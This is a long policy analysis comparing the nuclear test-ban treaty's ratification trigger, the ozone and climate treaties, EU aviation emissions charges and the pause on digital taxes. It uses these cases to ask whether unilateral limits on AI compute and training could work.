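The list has not changed since October 2025, when President Trump ordered his officials to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025), an arms control podcast, discusses how unclear this order was. Trump had addressed it to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons, and some people thought he meant missiles. In 2026 his administration accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which China denies. The United States had announced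 no nuclear test by October, according to the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk. The only new member in 2026 was Tonga, which is not one of the 44 and ratified on 7 July, according to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database.

### The arithmetic of a long list

If each of the 44 states had a 90% chance of ratifying and decided independently, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be 0.9^44, or about 1%. The table compares this with the chances under less demanding rules.

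| States that must ratify | Chance of entry into force |
|---|---|
| All 44 | 1% |
| The five nuclear powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan | 43% |
| The five nuclear powers | 59% |
| Two named states | 81% |
| Any 30 of the 44 | More than 99.99% |

On average, about 40 of the 44 states would ratify, which most diplomats would consider a great success, but the treaty would still almost certainly not take effect because it needs all 44. For even a 50% chance that all of them ratify, each state would have to be 98.4% likely to do so.

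Governments do not decide independently, and this can help or hurt a treaty's chances. If states tend to follow one another, a treaty that needs many of them is more likely to succeed than if each decided alone. In the extreme case, where all 44 always make the same choice, the chance of success is 90%, the same as for a single state. But a government that knows the treaty cannot take effect without it may hold out for concessions, as India did. Rivals may also wait for each other. Pakistan voted for the treaty at the UN but would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean until India signed.

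States also differ in how willing they are to ratify. The chance that all 44 listed states ratify cannot exceed the chance that the least willing one does. If India had a 5% chance of ratifying, the treaty had at most a 5% chance of taking effect, however willing the other 43 were.

The treaty would have entered into force long ago under any of the Geneva proposals that required only a set number of ratifications, since 148 states had ratified it by the end of 2008. Sweden's proposal would not have brought it into force, because it required ratification by the United States and China, and neither has ratified. Shortening the list of required states from 44 to five would therefore have made entry into force more likely but not guaranteed it.

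### What the Preparatory Commission built

The signatories began building the treaty's monitoring system without waiting for the 44. They set up a Preparatory Commission in Vienna, which started work on the system in 1997. Of the 337 planned facilities, more than 90% are ready. Some stations record vibrations in the ground, underwater sound or very low-frequency sound in the air. Others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear.

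The commission sends the data to all 188 signatories, including those that have not ratified. Russia hosts 32 of the facilities and finished the last of them in December 2023, a month after revoking its ratification. Robert Floyd, the head of the commission, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in late 2026 that Russia still runs them and sends their data to Vienna. A government can therefore abandon its legal commitment to a treaty and still help verify compliance.

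The network's first real trial was North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006. The explosion was small and only about 60% of the system was complete, but 20 stations detected the test. Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice*, judged that the network had proved its worth by the time of North Korea's third test. The network's designers had aimed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT anywhere in the world. Floyd puts the present threshold at 500 tons, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

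Funding is one of the organisation's weaknesses. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* reports that the EU is concerned about a budget with "zero nominal growth", meaning it does not rise with inflation. With inflation at 3% a year, it would lose about 14% of its buying power in five years. Some countries are also behind on their contributions.

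### National moratoria in place of a ban

The interim rule came from national decisions to stop testing, most of which preceded the treaty. The Soviet Union last tested in October 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. France suspended testing in 1992, resumed in 1995 and finished in January 1996. China stopped that July, two months before it signed the treaty. India complained during the talks that France and China were using these last tests to complete new weapon designs and collect data for computer simulations. Both countries agreed to stop once they had less need to test.

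Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The rate fell from about 40 a year to less than one every two years. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the treaty, and no signatory has openly tested since signing.

Floyd counts all 188 signatories as committed not to test, because signing a treaty creates a weak duty under general treaty law. That duty may have ended for the United States when the first Trump administration refused to seek ratification.

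In practice the moratoria depend on one another. When Russia revoked its ratification, it promised not to test as long as the United States did not. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, repeated in November 2026 that Russia would respond to an American test with "appropriate and proportionate" countermeasures. This conditional commitment is already in operation, and the monitoring network can check whether the United States has tested, at least for explosions above 500 tons.

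### What inspectors cannot do

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and sensors will never detect the smallest. To verify that none of those had taken place, governments would rely on consultations with each other, voluntary openness at former test sites and, as a last resort, on-site inspections. The commission cannot carry out such inspections until the treaty is in force, and nobody has the authority to order one because the treaty's governing bodies, including the Executive Council, do not exist yet. The commission can train for them, and in 2026 it held a rehearsal in Namibia, where about 250 experts from more than 60 countries played the inspectors, the inspected state and its accusers.

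The American accusation against China concerns this gap. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, explains in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the network may be unable to tell whether a small tremor came from a nuclear explosion, a conventional one or an earthquake. The data from June 2020 are inconclusive. Inspectors might have settled the matter if they had visited China's Lop Nur test site soon afterwards. The best evidence of a test is radioactive gases, which decay within weeks, so inspectors would have had much less to find by 2026, when the United States made its allegation public.

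Governments could arrange some access to nuclear sites without the treaty. Kimball's organisation and other campaigners proposed voluntary measures at test sites in 2005, but some states dismissed them as premature. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reports that American and Chinese officials have now discussed visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, and that the United States would be willing to talk about test sites too. The talks are informal, and China still refuses to discuss limits on its arsenal.

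### Did the wait fail?

Supporters of the trigger meant it to bind India, Israel and Pakistan, but none of the three has ratified, and India and Pakistan were testing within two years. In the theory of minimum participation, a country that refuses to join should suffer when the treaty collapses. Refusing has had few disadvantages here, because other countries kept to their moratoria anyway, and even a signatory that never ratifies receives the monitoring data.

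The strict rule also removed a source of pressure on the Senate. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 could take effect once any 65 states had ratified it. As the start date approached, the Clinton administration could warn senators that the convention would take effect without the United States and that the country would be excluded from important posts and decisions. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997. No president can give that warning about the test ban, which cannot take effect without the United States. A lower threshold might not have persuaded the Senate in 1999, but it would have given supporters a better argument.

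Kimball nonetheless calls the treaty one of the most successful agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. Testing has fallen, but the treaty is only partly responsible, since the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had stopped before negotiations began. It probably had more influence on when France and China stopped. It also set the same simple standard for every country and justified building a monitoring network that makes a large test very hard to hide.

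If the treaty had entered into force without the holdouts, it would have changed less than its supporters might hope. It would have bound mostly countries without nuclear weapons, which had already promised under the NPT not to acquire any. Inspectors could have visited Britain and France, but would have had no right to enter China or the United States until those countries ratified.

Most of the benefit therefore came from restraint and monitoring that did not depend on the 44 ratifications. The countries that mattered most also gave up unusually little by not testing. The United States had already carried out more than 1,000 tests, and a halt preserved its advantage over newcomers, which was India's main objection. A leading AI company would give up much more by stopping at its present scale of training.

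A government can end its voluntary moratorium on testing in a day. If the treaty were in force, a member that wanted to leave would have to give six months' notice and explain which extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Floyd expects that if one major nuclear power tested, others would probably follow.

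## Ozone and climate: acting first, and refusing to act until others do

In 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), nine years before governments agreed on a treaty to cut these chemicals. On greenhouse gases, by contrast, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining any climate treaty that did not also limit developing countries. The ozone treaty has cut emissions of the chemicals it covers by more than 95%, while the 1997 climate treaty took over seven years to enter into force and never bound the United States. Acting before a treaty rather than waiting for other countries may explain part of this difference, but acting on ozone was also far cheaper.

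### National bans and no treaty

CFCs were cheap, safe to handle and useful in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Americans, who used nearly half the world's CFCs, soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two other agencies banned CFC propellants in March 1978, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that aerosol production fell by nearly 95% at little cost. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans.

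The European Community did much less. In 1980 it froze its members' capacity to produce the two main CFCs and told them to cut aerosol use by 30% from 1976 levels. European companies had spare capacity and aerosol use was already falling, so the limits required little change. European governments thought the science too speculative, and Britain in particular listened to its large producer, Imperial Chemical Industries.

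American companies lost business by going first. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) estimates that they lost 20% of the global market because of the ban, and that the resulting overcapacity kept CFC prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. Meanwhile, scientists lowered their forecasts of ozone loss. In 1982, members of the American delegation said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

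A year later the United States asked other countries to copy its ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing extra. European governments refused. When the Vienna Convention was signed in March 1985, the United States had been setting an example for seven years, and its main competitor had still not followed. The convention committed its members to cooperate on research and exchange information, but contained no limits.

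### The threat of further American rules

Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The report alarmed the public and revived the talks. American companies also had the more immediate worry that their own government might regulate them again.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued EPA for failing to control CFCs after the agency called them a threat to health. In May 1986 a court approved a settlement that gave EPA a deadline for deciding whether to regulate. The agency could decide not to, but in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*, Colson and Kennedy (1987), two State Department lawyers, judged that the courts would not uphold that decision. Bills in Congress would have cut American CFCs by up to 95%, whatever other countries did.

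DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had identified substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped funding the work when the threat of regulation faded. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, so customers would not switch while CFCs remained available. By 1986 an environmental manager at DuPont and the head of the industry's lobby group both thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless companies acted. That September DuPont publicly supported international limits. It still saw no immediate hazard, but called it "prudent to limit worldwide emissions". A treaty would hold its European competitors to the same limits and create a world market for its new products.

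The Reagan administration reasoned similarly. In *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, Benedick (1987), the chief American negotiator, warned that if the talks failed, the courts or Congress might force the United States to act alone, "the worst possible outcome for U.S. industry and consumers". The State Department had argued in 1986 that acting alone before an agreement could undercut the global effort. So the prospect of national rules helped the treaty, but American officials wanted the treaty partly to avoid those rules.

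Other governments noticed how firm the American position was. West Germany and Japan told US officials that American arguments had led them to rethink. By June 1987 the European Community had proposed a freeze followed by a 20% cut, and was willing to consider a further 30%.

Some American officials tried to stop the treaty by adding conditions. According to Benedick, the Interior Department and the White House science office called for mandatory verification and for nearly all potential producers to join. He considered both desirable but advised against making either an absolute condition. Reagan sided with the State Department and EPA that month.

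### What the Montreal Protocol added

The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required them to cut CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998. UNEP's *Article 16* set the treaty to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of 1986 consumption had ratified it by then. Enough states ratified in time, and the treaty took effect on that date.

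The trigger could have been much harder to meet. The Los Angeles Times' *Spraying Doom on a Good Effort* (1987) describes a late American demand that countries with 10% of world production be able to block entry into force, instead of the 40% in the draft. The administration wanted to protect American companies from competitors outside the treaty, but its rule would have let any major producer block the treaty, much as any of 44 states can block the test-ban treaty. Under the final rule, a country or bloc needed more than a third of consumption to hold up the treaty by itself.

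EPA (1987) published its plan for carrying out the protocol that December, and the timing of the new American limits also depended on when the treaty entered into force. So although the United States had banned aerosols on its own, when that was cheap, it made the much larger cut together with other countries.

Trade restrictions gave other countries a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and later restricted trade in products that contained them. Each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, so staying out became less attractive. The restrictions also reduced the danger that production would move abroad. The economist Scott Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, attributes the protocol's success partly to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement.

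Sanctions alone might not have brought in poorer countries, which had contributed little to the problem and wanted refrigerators. The protocol let them increase their CFC use, up to a set level, for ten years before they had to cut it. In 1990 richer members created a fund to help poorer ones pay for the change, and members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. The National Security Archive (2024) reports that every country has since ratified the protocol.

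National action continued alongside the treaty. In March 1988, while Congress was considering rules stricter than the protocol, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. The United States later brought its phase-out forward to the end of 1995.

### The Senate's conditions for a climate treaty

Climate diplomacy also began with a framework convention, signed in 1992, that set no binding limits on emissions. In 1995 its members agreed to negotiate limits for industrial countries and exempted developing countries from new commitments in that round.

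In July 1997, the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution (*S. Res. 98*), which said the United States should not sign a treaty that limited industrial countries' emissions unless it also set "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries "within the same compliance period". It also opposed signing any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy.

The resolution was not binding, but it made clear that the Senate would refuse to approve such a treaty. As Sunstein points out, even the Montreal Protocol had not held developing countries to the same timetable, so the condition amounted to refusing any commitment. The Senate also promised nothing in return if China and India accepted limits, and a senator could still have objected on the grounds of economic harm.

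The Kyoto Protocol, agreed that December, gave the United States a target of 7% below its 1990 emissions for 2008–2012 and set no limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but said it would not seek ratification without "meaningful participation" from developing countries. Congress barred EPA from spending money even to prepare rules to implement it. President Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, citing the exemption for China and India as well as the cost.

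No interim rule applied to the United States while it held out. Waiting made joining much more expensive, because by 2004 US emissions were 15.8% above the 1990 level and would have had to fall by about a fifth to reach the country's Kyoto target.

### How Russia became pivotal

The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 parties ratified it, including industrial countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1%, so it could not block the treaty alone. But when it and Australia (2.1%) refused to ratify, the remaining industrial countries accounted for only 61.8%. Without Russia's 17.4%, they could reach no more than 44.4%, so the treaty could not take effect unless Russia ratified it.

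Russia used this position to bargain. In 2001 other governments nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the treaty took effect in February 2005.

Yet Kyoto required no cuts from Russia. Russia only had to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level, and economic collapse had already reduced them to about 70% of that level by 1997. It could sell the unused allowance to other countries, although the American withdrawal had removed the largest likely buyer. A trigger based on shares of emissions avoids giving every listed state a veto, but each refusal by a large emitter gives the remaining states more leverage, including states that contribute nothing.

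Ratification did not guarantee cuts either. Sunstein, using figures for 2003, expected most EU members to miss their targets. The 15 countries that were in the EU in 1997 eventually cut their combined emissions by nearly 12%, more than the 8% they had promised, partly because of the recession after 2008.

### Europe's offer of 20% or 30%

In March 2007 the European Union promised to cut its emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. It would raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries made comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. Unlike the EU's aviation emissions law, the offer imposed no charges on foreign companies.

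The Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009 produced voluntary pledges but no binding treaty. The EU decided its condition had not been met and kept the 20% target. It had never defined "comparable" or "adequately", so other governments could not know what would secure the larger cut. They also had little to gain from it, because the extra reduction equalled roughly 1% of the world's annual emissions, which was unlikely to change American or Chinese policy.

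The EU's unconditional promise still applied when its conditional offer failed. EU emissions were about a quarter below their 1990 level in 2019, and more than 30% below it in 2020, when the pandemic reduced travel and industry. A government that adopts some limits and makes stricter ones conditional on other countries acting therefore keeps part of the benefit if none do. But the condition can keep its target below what it could achieve alone.

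### Did acting first make the difference?

Sunstein attributes the two outcomes mainly to what American officials thought each treaty would cost and achieve. The table gives the estimates in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for ozone and 1990 prices for climate. The ozone figures come from the EPA, and Sunstein compiled the climate figures from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

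| Effect on the United States | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 21 | 325 |
| Benefit if it acts alone | 1,373 | 0 |
| Net result if it acts alone | +1,352 | −325 |
| Benefit if the treaty's members all act | 3,575 | 12 |
| Net result if they all act | +3,554 | −313 |

On these figures, neither treaty matches the games in the earlier two-state example, where a state gains from restraint only if the other state also shows restraint. The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, and to lose from complying with Kyoto even if every member complied. The President's Council of Economic Advisers reached a similar conclusion about ozone in May 1987, estimating that a freeze and a 20% cut would prevent about 993,000 American deaths, with benefits about 100 times the costs. The National Security Archive credits this study with helping to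 overcome opposition in Reagan's cabinet.

The United States still needed a treaty, because acting alone would have delayed ozone loss without preventing it. EPA projected that the ozone layer would be 15.7% thinner by 2050 with no controls, 10.4% thinner if only the United States acted, and 1.9% thinner under the treaty. By 2100 the loss would be 50% with no controls, 49% with American action alone, and 1.2% under the treaty. American action alone would make little difference by then because other countries' emissions would have grown so much.

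The payoffs don't explain everything. European countries also stood to avoid many skin cancers, yet their governments resisted cuts for years, largely to protect their producers. Earlier policy also affected the payoffs. The aerosol ban left American companies with less to lose from a treaty, and the threat of more rules gave them a reason to develop substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary. National action therefore deserves some credit, mostly for changing what companies wanted. There is little sign that the 1978 ban persuaded foreign governments by example.

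The climate figures are more contested. *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (Barrett, 1998) found that the total benefits of Kyoto's cuts should exceed their costs if countries made them in the cheapest way. Sunstein's figures show a net loss for the world of roughly $120 billion to $240 billion, but he acknowledges that they depend on disputed assumptions, such as how much weight to give future generations and the risk of catastrophe. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone depletion. According to the editors' summary of *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008), a shorter version of Sunstein's article, Magraw also criticised cost-benefit analysis as a method.

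### Which treaty AI resembles

AI compute shares some features with each problem.

| Point | Ozone | Climate | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Fewer than six major companies | Most of the economy | Like ozone, since few companies make advanced chips or train the largest models |
| Substitutes | Ready within years, at little cost to most users | Expensive in 1997 | More like climate, since no replacement offers the same abilities without large training runs |
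| Pressure on outsiders | Trade restrictions | None in Kyoto | Like ozone, if the countries that make chips take part |
| Loss from going first | Market share | Higher energy costs | Worse than either, if a lead in AI brings military dominance |
| Gain from acting alone | Large | Almost none expected | Disputed |

The dispute over acting alone matters most. Lifland and colleagues think an American slowdown would reduce danger at home and also slow Chinese companies that copy American models. If so, a limit might be worth adopting alone, as the CFC cuts were. Sacks thinks every month of the American lead matters, which makes acting alone look more like complying with Kyoto, a large sacrifice for little benefit. Nobody has estimated these effects for AI in a way that both sides accept. Even on ozone, Reagan had to overrule cabinet members who opposed deep cuts.

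Even on the more hopeful view, a country acting alone would probably gain less time with AI than with ozone. American CFC cuts would have slowed the damage to the ozone layer for decades before other countries' emissions outweighed them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if American AI companies stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

AI companies also lack DuPont's reason to welcome a worldwide limit. DuPont expected to sell a more profitable product once governments restricted the old one, but AI companies would have no such replacement to sell if governments capped training runs. A company that already faced a cap at home would have good reason to want foreign competitors under the same rule, but it could also lobby to repeal the cap, which would be cheaper than waiting for a treaty. American chemical companies had less hope of escaping domestic limits by lobbying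 in 1987, because a court had set EPA a deadline and the Senate had voted 80 to 2 for deep cuts.

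## Aviation emissions and digital taxes: national measures suspended for international talks

In 2008, a year after making its climate pledge, the EU passed a law to charge every airline flying to or from Europe for its carbon emissions. After other governments threatened to retaliate, the EU suspended most of the charge so that a UN agency could work out a global scheme. In 2021, 137 jurisdictions similarly promised to impose no new taxes on digital companies while they prepared a treaty. Airlines now have a global scheme, but it is much less demanding than the original EU law. The tax treaty had not opened for signature by the start of 2026.

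### A charge on every airline

In the EU's emissions market, a company must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and the number of allowances falls every year. A 2008 law extended this market to airlines from January 2012. It applied to all flights to and from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and counted emissions over the whole journey, so an American airline flying from Los Angeles to Frankfurt would have needed allowances even for the fuel it burned over Nevada.

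Foreign governments objected that the EU was regulating flights outside its own airspace. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2011, in a case brought by American airlines. China then forbade its airlines to join the scheme without government permission, and the US Congress worked on a bill to let the transport secretary bar American airlines from it. Most airlines still cooperated at first. In May 2012 the European Commission said that all but ten airlines, eight Chinese and two Indian, had filed the emissions data it required.

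That November the Commission proposed to "stop the clock" for a year. According to T&E, a Brussels campaign group, the pause was meant to give the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, "breathing space" to reach a global agreement. Business Travel News wrote that airlines would not have to report emissions from flights between the EU and other countries, and would face no penalty for those flights. Flights within Europe stayed in the market, so part of the law still applied during the talks.

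The EU's stated purpose was to help ICAO, but groups on both sides of the debate put more weight on foreign threats. Destination 2050, an alliance of European aviation companies, traces the suspension to reactions abroad, including the ban in Congress. Carbon Market Watch, which wanted the full law, also calls outside pressure the main reason in *Defending EU sovereignty and values in response to US trade pressure*. The Senate had passed the American bill in September, before the Commission's announcement, although President Obama signed it only afterward.

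### A one-year pause that lasted until 2026

In October 2013 ICAO's assembly promised to develop a global market-based measure, decide on it in 2016 and apply it from 2020. The assembly adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA) in October 2016, and the pilot phase began in 2021. The EU renewed its suspension during this period.

| EU decision | End of the exemption for flights outside Europe | Next step at ICAO |
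|---|---|---|
| 2013 | After one year | The assembly of autumn 2013 |
| 2014 | End of 2016 | A decision on a global measure |
| 2017 | End of 2023 | The pilot phase of CORSIA |
| 2023 | End of 2026 | Evidence of how CORSIA works |

At each deadline, ICAO had made some progress and had another step ahead of it. Letting the suspension lapse would have reopened the dispute with the United States and China just before that step, so the EU always had a defensible reason to wait.

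The EU also made the conditions stricter over time. An older version of the law, preserved in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), required the Commission to report on ICAO's progress before 2019 and regularly afterwards. A report by itself changed nothing for airlines. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/958* (2023) went further. Its preamble describes the extension to 31 December 2026 as one that "should be the last", and it set two tests for CORSIA:

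- ICAO's assembly had to strengthen the scheme by the end of 2025, in line with its own goal of net-zero emissions by 2050 and towards the goals of the Paris climate agreement.
- The countries applying the scheme had to account for at least 70% of international aviation emissions.

If CORSIA failed either test, the Commission was to propose, "as appropriate", charging all flights leaving Europe, starting in January 2027. Arriving flights would be exempt, so the old dispute over foreign airspace would apply only to departing flights. The Commission had until 1 July 2026 to publish its assessment.

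### What CORSIA asks of airlines

Under CORSIA, airlines can buy credits from climate projects elsewhere instead of cutting their own emissions. They need credits only for emissions above 85% of the 2019 level, according to the German research institute SWP (2026). If carbon dioxide emissions on the covered routes equal those of 2019, airlines must offset 15% of them. If emissions are 20% higher, airlines must offset 29%, because 35 of every 120 tonnes are above that threshold.

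ICAO originally set the baseline at the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions. The pandemic made 2020 emissions far lower than expected, so the agency used 2019 alone for the pilot phase. Emissions stayed below that level from 2021 to 2023, so airlines had nothing to offset. In 2022 ICAO chose 85% of 2019 emissions as the baseline for the years up to 2035. The directive estimates that, for the routes expected to be covered in 2027, this raised the baseline from about 373 million tonnes to 439 million, so at 2019 levels of flying airlines would have to offset about 77 million tonnes instead of 143 million. ICAO weakened the scheme compared with its original rule, but not compared with what governments had expected in 2016, since without the pandemic that rule would probably have been looser than the present one.

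The EU now auctions all aviation allowances, whereas in 2012 it would have given airlines most of them free. The price of the certificates that importers buy under the EU's carbon border levy is a good guide to the allowance price, because it follows the allowance auctions. The certificates cost €82.32 a tonne in the third quarter of 2026, according to SteelOrbis, the trade site that published Kefeli's *EU agrees to raise ETS market stability reserve allowance threshold* (2026). The table applies that price to a flight that emits 100 tonnes and assumes total emissions are at their 2019 level. The €20 credit price is illustrative.

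| System | Tonnes the airline pays for | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| EU market | 100 | €8,232 |
| CORSIA, if a credit costs as much as an allowance | 15 | €1,235 |
| CORSIA, if a credit costs €20 | 15 | €300 |

CORSIA applies to routes that no European law could reach, such as flights between Japan and Australia. An aviation group quoted by Euronews (2026) says the scheme covers about 60% of carbon dioxide from international flights. But if airlines offset 15% of the emissions on those routes, that is only about 9% of emissions from all international flights.

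### The verdict of July 2026

The European Commission published its findings on 17 July, about two weeks late. In its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), it concluded that CORSIA had failed both tests. ICAO had not strengthened the scheme, and participating countries accounted for less than 70% of emissions.

However, the Commission proposed to start charging in 2029 rather than 2027, and only for departing flights to airports within 5,000 kilometres of the largest airport in the centre of the EU, which GreenAir News takes to be Frankfurt. Airlines would pay for flights to Istanbul and Dubai but not to New York or Beijing, and could deduct what they spend on CORSIA. Clyde & Co's *EU-ETS* (2026) explains that flights outside Europe would keep their exemption through 2027 and 2028, so another suspension would follow the "last" one.

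The Commission had first planned to charge all departing flights, according to officials quoted in a Financial Times report that Exame's *Nova regra da UE para aviação cobra emissões* (2026) summarises. Its transport, industry and trade departments resisted, partly because they feared retaliation. The distance limit excludes flights to American and Chinese airports. It also has a commercial purpose, since passengers might otherwise change planes in Turkey or the Gulf to avoid the charge.

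The limit is a poor way to persuade countries to join CORSIA. Flights to Brazil, India and China would stay exempt, although these countries' failure to join helps explain why the scheme missed the 70% mark. Airlines would have to pay for flights to Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, which had both joined. A government could reasonably conclude from this that being far away, or able to retaliate, protects its airlines better than joining.

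The objectors still opposed the expansion despite its narrower scope. ICAO (2026) said it would undermine the only globally agreed measure. The US Department of Transportation was "deeply concerned", although no scheduled flight to the United States would pay. Campaigners wanted broader coverage. T&E's *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport* estimates that the proposal would cover about 59% of emissions from flights leaving Europe, but on the day of the announcement the same group said 47% would remain exempt, which implies coverage of about 53%.

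### Did the Commission judge too early?

Taking part in CORSIA becomes mandatory for most large aviation countries on 1 January 2027, six months after the Commission counted the participants. In a June statement to the Council of the EU, six member states argued for keeping flights inside Europe in the EU carbon market and other flights under CORSIA. Slovenia later asked for a reassessment after the mandatory phase begins.

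The figures in the 2023 directive give this some support. A baseline of 439 million tonnes implies that the routes expected to be covered in 2027 produced about 516 million tonnes in 2019, or 85% of all international aviation emissions. If every country joined on time, CORSIA would easily pass the 70% test. It would still fail the other test, because wider participation does not change the baseline. ICAO's "mandatory" rules are also less binding than the word suggests, because a country can notify the agency that its own rules differ. EU members did this to protect their emissions market.

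The Commission would assess CORSIA again in 2032. If the scheme is then "ambitious, efficient and successful", the EU would return to charging only flights within Europe and to a few neighbours, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). If not, it may consider charging all departing flights. The 70% test could produce a clear answer, but this one has no numerical threshold, so an airline, an environmental group and a trade ministry could each reach a different answer from the same data.

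The proposal still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Politis' *Αντιδράσεις στην ΕΕ για την επέκταση του ETS στις πτήσεις εκτός Ευρώπης* reports that about half of the member states opposed the extension at a meeting of transport ministers on 30 November. France led the opposition, citing the events of 2012, while Denmark and Sweden supported the Commission. Dekarbo update's *Reforma emisních povolenek se komplikuje* reports that the Parliament's environment committee had moved its vote to 7 December and that environment ministers hoped to settle their position on 11 December. Final adoption was not expected before 2027.

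The existing suspension expires on 31 December 2026, and unless lawmakers act first, the original law will apply again to flights outside Europe. Airlines hand over allowances for each year's emissions by the following September, so lawmakers would have until September 2028 to cancel the charge for 2027. France and its allies together have nearly half of the EU's population, enough to block the proposal in the Council, but blocking it would not get them what they want, because if no law passes, long-haul flights lose their exemption as well.

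### The promise not to tax digital companies

Digital companies can earn a great deal in a country where they have no office or factory, yet pay little tax on their profits there. From 2019 several governments introduced digital services taxes, which fall on revenue from local users instead of on profits. France charged 3% and Britain 2%. Most of the companies that paid were American. In June 2021 the United States announced tariffs on about $2 billion of goods from six countries with such taxes, but immediately suspended them to allow time for talks.

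The talks took place among some 140 jurisdictions under the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. On 8 October 2021, 136 of them backed a joint statement, and another joined soon afterwards. They agreed to write a multilateral convention giving the countries where customers live a right to tax part of the largest companies' profits. Members would remove their digital taxes once the convention took effect. They would also impose no newly enacted digital tax on any company until 31 December 2023 or the convention's entry into force, whichever came first.

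The statement was a political promise that no court could enforce. It also treated countries unequally. Those that already had a digital tax could keep collecting it, while Canada, which had announced one but not yet passed it, had to wait. Later that month, the United States agreed to drop its tariff threat against Austria, Britain, France, Italy and Spain, and those countries agreed to credit companies for part of the digital tax they paid in the interim.

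By July 2023 the convention was still unfinished. 138 jurisdictions agreed to hold back for another year, but only if at least 30 countries, home to at least 60% of the parent companies that the new rules would affect, signed the convention by the end of 2023. Canada refused to accept the extension. The OECD published the convention's text in October but did not open it for signature, so the condition was not met and the promise lapsed on 31 December. Negotiators then aimed for a signing ceremony by the end of June 2024, but missed that date as well.

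American consent would have been necessary at every stage. The convention can enter into force only if at least 30 states ratify it and those states together hold at least 600 of 999 points, which reflect how many of the affected companies have their headquarters in each state. The United States has 486 points, so all the other states together have only 513. On the same weights, the 2023 extension also could not have taken effect without an American signature. Many senators opposed the deal, which made American ratification unlikely. The other governments had in effect promised not to impose their taxes until the United States, whose companies they wanted to tax, agreed.

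### Canada acts alone

In December 2021, Canada published a draft law for a digital tax that would apply from 2024 only if the convention had not taken effect. The law came into force on 28 June 2024. It imposed a 3% tax on revenue from Canadian users above C$20 million, for corporate groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million. The tax also covered revenue earned since January 2022, so Canada would lose no tax revenue by waiting. A later charge on aviation emissions, by contrast, cannot remove the carbon dioxide from past flights.

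In August 2024, President Biden's administration requested formal consultations with Canada over its digital tax under the North American trade agreement. In January 2025, President Trump declared that the OECD deal had no force in the United States, and in February he threatened tariffs on countries with digital taxes. On 27 June 2025, three days before the first Canadian payments were due, he broke off trade talks with Canada over the tax. Canada announced on 29 June that it would withdraw the tax.

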